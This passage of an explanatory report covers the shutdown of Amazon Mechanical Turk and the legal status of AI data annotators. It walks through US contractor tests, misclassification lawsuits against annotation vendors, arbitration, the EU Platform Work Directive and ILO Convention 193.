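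Pawloski called the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected" in the magazine In These Times, and described hearing from dozens of workers when the news broke. They reminisced about favourite jobs, such as finding brick kilns in satellite images to help track child labour, and about harder ones that involved looking at pictures of beheadings. Turkopticon had helped more than 1,000 people with mistaken suspensions over the previous few years. It now also supports workers on other platforms, where many of its members had already moved.

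### What requesters lost

The insurance and travel companies that still used the site were "scrambling" to find another supplier, according to The Next Web's account of Pawloski's interview. TechRepublic reports that Amazon named no official replacement. A company could hire a specialised vendor, but it would lose the ability to post a few small tasks without negotiating a contract.

Some academic studies could not easily move to another platform because they surveyed the same people several times, and many researchers knew their participants only by their Mechanical Turk account IDs. Researchers who had neither finished nor collected other contact details by September 30 would have lost those participants. CloudResearch could also no longer recruit its screened workers through the site.

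### Demand for human annotation continued

Mechanical Turk's closure is weak evidence about overall demand for annotation. The marketplace also sold survey responses and routine data work, so it could have lost customers for reasons unrelated to AI training. Its competitors were still recruiting people to write and judge training data when it closed. Amazon itself appeared to be buying such work, according to the supplier list SOMO published in March.

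But annotators can lose work even when developers spend as much on annotation as before. Suppose a developer once paid $6,000, including Amazon's fee, for 100,000 simple image labels that took 30 seconds each, or about 833 hours of work. If the developer now spends the same $6,000 on a specialist at $100 an hour, it gets 60 hours of work. That is 93% fewer hours, and few of the people who labelled the images could do the new job.

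## Employee or contractor: the lawsuits, the EU directive and the ILO standard

An annotator who signed a contractor agreement can still legally be an employee. Under a 2024 US federal regulation, the annotator's status depends on how the two sides actually work together, so a company can't remove an employee's right to the minimum wage by calling them a contractor.

A hypothetical annotator in Los Angeles compares chatbot answers for a vendor. She has no clients of her own, but she chooses her hours and is free to work for rival platforms. The vendor sets her hourly rate, records her screen and removes people whose work is poor.

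### California's ABC test

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things. The state's supreme court adopted this "ABC" test in a 2018 case about delivery drivers, and a law called AB 5 extended it in 2020. According to U.S. Department of Labor guidance, a company that fails any one part cannot treat the worker as a contractor.

| Part | What the vendor must prove | The Los Angeles annotator |
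|---|---|---|
| A | She is free from its control, under the contract and in practice | Disputed: she chooses her hours, but the vendor records her screen |
| B | Her work is outside the usual course of its business | Very hard to prove, because the vendor sells annotation |
| C | She has an independent business doing the same kind of work | Very hard to prove, because she has no clients |

The vendor might reply that it only runs software connecting people with projects. Uber made a similar argument about its drivers, and a California judge rejected it in 2020. Voters later exempted app-based drivers from the test, but the exemption does not cover annotators.

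AB 5 exempts some professionals, such as licensed lawyers who are practising their profession, and they fall under an older and more flexible test instead. A vendor could argue that this exemption covers a lawyer who writes rubrics, though it is debatable whether grading a chatbot's contract review counts as practising law.

### The federal test changes in January 2027

Under U.S. federal law, a worker is an employee if she depends economically on the company and a contractor if she is in business for herself. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet 13* (2024) lists six factors, none of which automatically outweighs the others: the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, both sides' investments, the permanence of the relationship, the company's control, how central the work is to the company's business, and the worker's skill and initiative.

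In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor told its investigators to stop using this version of its rule, although it still applied to private lawsuits. On November 19, 2026, the department announced a replacement, effective January 22, 2027. The new rule's two "core" factors are control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment. Skill, permanence and whether the work is part of "an integrated unit of production" can also count.

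Under the department's February proposal, these other factors would rarely outweigh the core factors if both core factors pointed the same way, according to L&E Global's *DOL's Proposed 2026 Independent Contractor Rule*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the proposal also dropped the separate question of whether the work was central to the company's business. Annotation is central to a company that sells it, so this change would remove one of the stronger arguments for employee status.

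| Fact | 2024 rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses her hours and may work for rivals | Suggests a contractor | Suggests a contractor, under a core factor |
| The vendor records her screen | Suggests an employee | Disputed |
| The vendor sets her rate, and she earns more only by working longer | Suggests an employee | Probably suggests an employee, under a core factor |
| Her work is the vendor's main product | Suggests an employee | Carries little weight by itself |

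She would have a good case for employee status under the 2024 rule and a less certain one under the new rule. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Department of Labor Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) notes that, under the proposal, setting one's own schedule, choosing projects and working for competitors all pointed towards contractor status. But the new rule largely restores one from 2021, under which being able to earn more only by working longer or faster pointed towards employee status. If the core factors conflict, a court would have to give more thought to the other factors.

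Lawyers for gig companies see the change as helpful. In *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work*, Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) argue that it recognises the initiative workers show in choosing jobs. That argument fits a consultant who picks from several well-paid projects better than an annotator who takes whatever task appears in a queue.

The new rule also gives a company's actual practices more weight than its contract. A vendor may promise that contractors can work at any time, but if it releases tasks only for half an hour on a Sunday evening, they have little real choice about when to work. The same principle helps a vendor whose contract allows it to inspect workers' screens if it never does so.

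The department's view does not bind the courts. Reed Smith's *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* explains that this view has carried less weight since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The department's view can still protect a company that relied on it in good faith, even if a judge later disagrees. The rule does not change state law, and California still applies its stricter test (DLA Piper, 2026).

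### What the workers allege

Most of the known American lawsuits accuse vendors of misclassifying employees as contractors. Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024, alleging that it misclassified people who worked through Outlier and did not pay them for all their time. Amber Rogowicz brought similar claims the next month. Six other workers then sued in federal court over safety as well as pay, alleging that writing about violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically.

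In May 2025 Dominique Cavalier sued Surge AI, alleging that it misclassified workers on its DataAnnotation platform and did not pay them for training. Mercor has also faced suits over whether its contractors are employees.

Scale told Silva that people on Remotasks were "independent contractors who choose when and how much they work". Workers' freedom to choose their hours is relevant to control, but in California it does not satisfy part B of the state's test. Scale would also have to show that annotation is outside its usual business, or that an exemption applies.

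The US Labor Department also investigated Scale's pay practices. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that the inquiry had been open since at least August 2024, and in May that the department had dropped it. That decision was not a ruling that Scale had obeyed the law, and it does not prevent workers from suing.

Settlements also leave the question open. In 2012 Christopher Otey sued CrowdFlower, an annotation company that gave people small tasks through sites such as Mechanical Turk, and argued that these workers were entitled to the federal minimum wage. CrowdFlower later settled with the workers for about $585,000, so the court never decided whether they were employees.

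### Arbitration and small claims

Many platforms require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. Mechanical Turk's agreement had such a clause. Silva cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil report that another platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that employers can generally enforce agreements like these.

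Suppose a platform underpays 10,000 annotators by $200 each. A class action would be worth $2 million, but few lawyers would take a single $200 claim, so a worker who has to arbitrate alone often does nothing. An arbitrator's decision also does not set a precedent for other workers. Companies argue that arbitration is quicker and cheaper than court, which may be true for large individual claims.

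Workers have sometimes used these arbitration clauses against companies by filing thousands of claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which required it to pay about $9.5 million in fees before an arbitrator had decided any of the claims. Annotators could try the same tactic, but they would have to find one another, and many know their colleagues only from a chat channel that the platform controls.

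Workers in California can also sue on the state's behalf for penalties over labour violations. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that a worker whose own claim goes to arbitration can still pursue penalties for violations against colleagues. A waiver is therefore less effective in California than in most other states.

### Monitoring as evidence of control

A vendor that watches its contractors closely can catch more cheating, but it also gives them evidence that it controls their work. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2024 guidance counts supervision "via technological means" as control, along with setting pay rates and disciplining workers. Mercor's screenshots and deductions for idle time look a lot like such supervision.

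Checking finished work through test questions and expert reviews is legally safer than using software to record how workers spend their time. According to Duane Morris (2026), the February proposal would not have counted a requirement to "meet contractually agreed-upon deadlines or quality control standards" as control. A business that buys 100 rubrics from another business can reject the bad ones without becoming its employer.

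The 2024 guidance was less favorable to companies. It excused control only when the sole purpose was to comply with a specific law or regulation, not when a company was enforcing its customers' standards. A vendor's screenshot requirement could therefore still count as control even if its client had asked for the screenshots.

Identity checks can make annotators look less like contractors. An independent business can usually send someone else to do a job, and under the 2024 guidance, hiring one's own workers is a sign of contractor status. But an AI developer that pays for a particular nurse's judgement needs her to do the work herself, so the vendor forbids her to share her account.

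Monitoring workers less would not help a vendor in California much. It would help with part A of the test, but the vendor would still sell annotation and the worker would still have no clients of their own. A vendor has more to gain from monitoring less under the new federal rule, where control is a core factor. It might then have to spend more on checking the answers, or accept that some contractors will use chatbots.

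Hiring annotators as employees would remove the conflict. Sama's annotators were already employees, so the company could supervise them without risking a change in their legal status. European privacy law would still limit what an employer could record, but the vendor would no longer need to understate its control over the work.

### What employee status would cost

The effect of employee status on pay depends on which minimum wage law applies. The American annotator in the earlier example was paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and spent eight more hours waiting unpaid, which averages $11.76 an hour. Federal courts generally test for minimum wage violations by dividing a week's total pay by the total hours worked. This annotator's average is above the federal minimum of $7.25, so employee status would add nothing to their pay under the federal minimum wage, even if all the waiting counted as work.

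In California the minimum wage was $16.90 in 2026, and an employer must pay it for every hour worked.

| Weekly cost for 37 hours | Contractor | California employee on the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $435.00 | $625.30 |
| Employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes | None | $47.84 |
| Total | $435.00 | $673.14 |

The vendor would pay about 55% more, not counting insurance and sick leave. The difference could be smaller, because waiting may not count as work if someone is free to go out or do something else. Mandatory training is much more likely to count.

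Some contractors could lose work if courts reclassified them as employees. A vendor could pass the added cost on to its client, but it might also hire fewer people, limit their hours, as RaterLabs did, or avoid states with high minimum wages, as Mercor did when it recruited for Nova.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, welcomed the new federal rule and said it would help sole proprietors as well as gig companies. This argument is reasonable for some annotators. A retired physicist who writes a few problems a month for three vendors may prefer a high fee to sick pay, and may really be self-employed.

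American law does not require employees to work fixed shifts, which weakens the argument from flexibility. An employer could let annotators log in whenever they liked, but it would have a reason to restrict their hours if it had to pay them when there were no tasks. Contractors currently give the vendor flexibility by going unpaid during those hours, and the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that they get no higher hourly rate in return.

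### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union (EU) regulates automated management even where workers remain self-employed. Directive 2024/2831 covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be online, so the directive can cover annotation platforms. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law.

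The directive presumes that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate "direction and control", and the platform then has to prove otherwise. Unlike California's test, the directive requires some evidence of control before the burden of proof shifts. Each country applies its own definition. The European Commission had proposed a common list of criteria, but governments did not agree to it.

National definitions of an employee can lead to opposite results. In 2020 Germany's highest labour court ruled that a man who had done almost 3,000 small jobs for a platform, such as photographing shop displays, was an employee. Accepting one job did not oblige him to take another, but the platform's rating system gave him a strong reason to keep going. Two years later France's highest court ruled that people who did similar tasks for the platform Clic and Walk were not employees, because they were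 free to accept or abandon the tasks.

Some countries had platform laws before the deadline. Since 2023, Portugal has presumed that platform workers are employees when certain signs of control are present, and its law includes online work. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders, so it does not protect annotators. If a government misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to court, but a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

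The rules on automated systems protect both contractors and employees. Platforms may not use these systems to process private conversations, infer someone's emotional state or collect data while the person is not working. Regulators can fine a platform that breaks the data rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These limits still allow some identity checks. A platform may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's faces, but it may compare a new selfie with one the same worker provided earlier. Outlier could therefore check that an account holder is still present, subject to the EU's general privacy law. Regular screenshots are riskier because they could capture a private message.

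A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for suspending or closing an account or for refusing to pay for finished work, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. An annotator wrongly flagged by software that detects chatbot use would at least learn why the platform had not paid.

The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An American company must therefore follow the rules for an annotator in Lisbon. The directive does not cover an annotator in Nairobi who works openly for a European company, or one who uses a borrowed Italian account, even though the platform believes that person is in Italy.

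### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has adopted a treaty that could cover those workers. On June 12, 2026, its annual conference approved Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Delegates of governments, employers and unions vote separately, so the totals are not counts of countries. The convention deals with pay, safety, social security, automated management and the correct classification of workers.

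Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that the convention covers both employees and the self-employed. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the convention addresses, alongside delivery and driving. Annotators would therefore have some protection without first having to win a dispute about their employment status.

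The vote did not give anyone new rights by itself. A country must first ratify the convention, then put its principles into national law and enforce them, as WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* explains. ILO members normally have a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases, to bring a new convention before their legislature or other competent authority, but they do not have to ratify it. A convention usually comes into force a year after two countries ratify it.

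The United States, where most of the vendors in Silva's list have their headquarters, has ratified only 14 ILO conventions. Countries where many annotators live, such as Kenya and the Philippines, may have more to gain from this one. But they also compete for the work, and a government that ratified it would still need a way to make US platforms pay local annotators.
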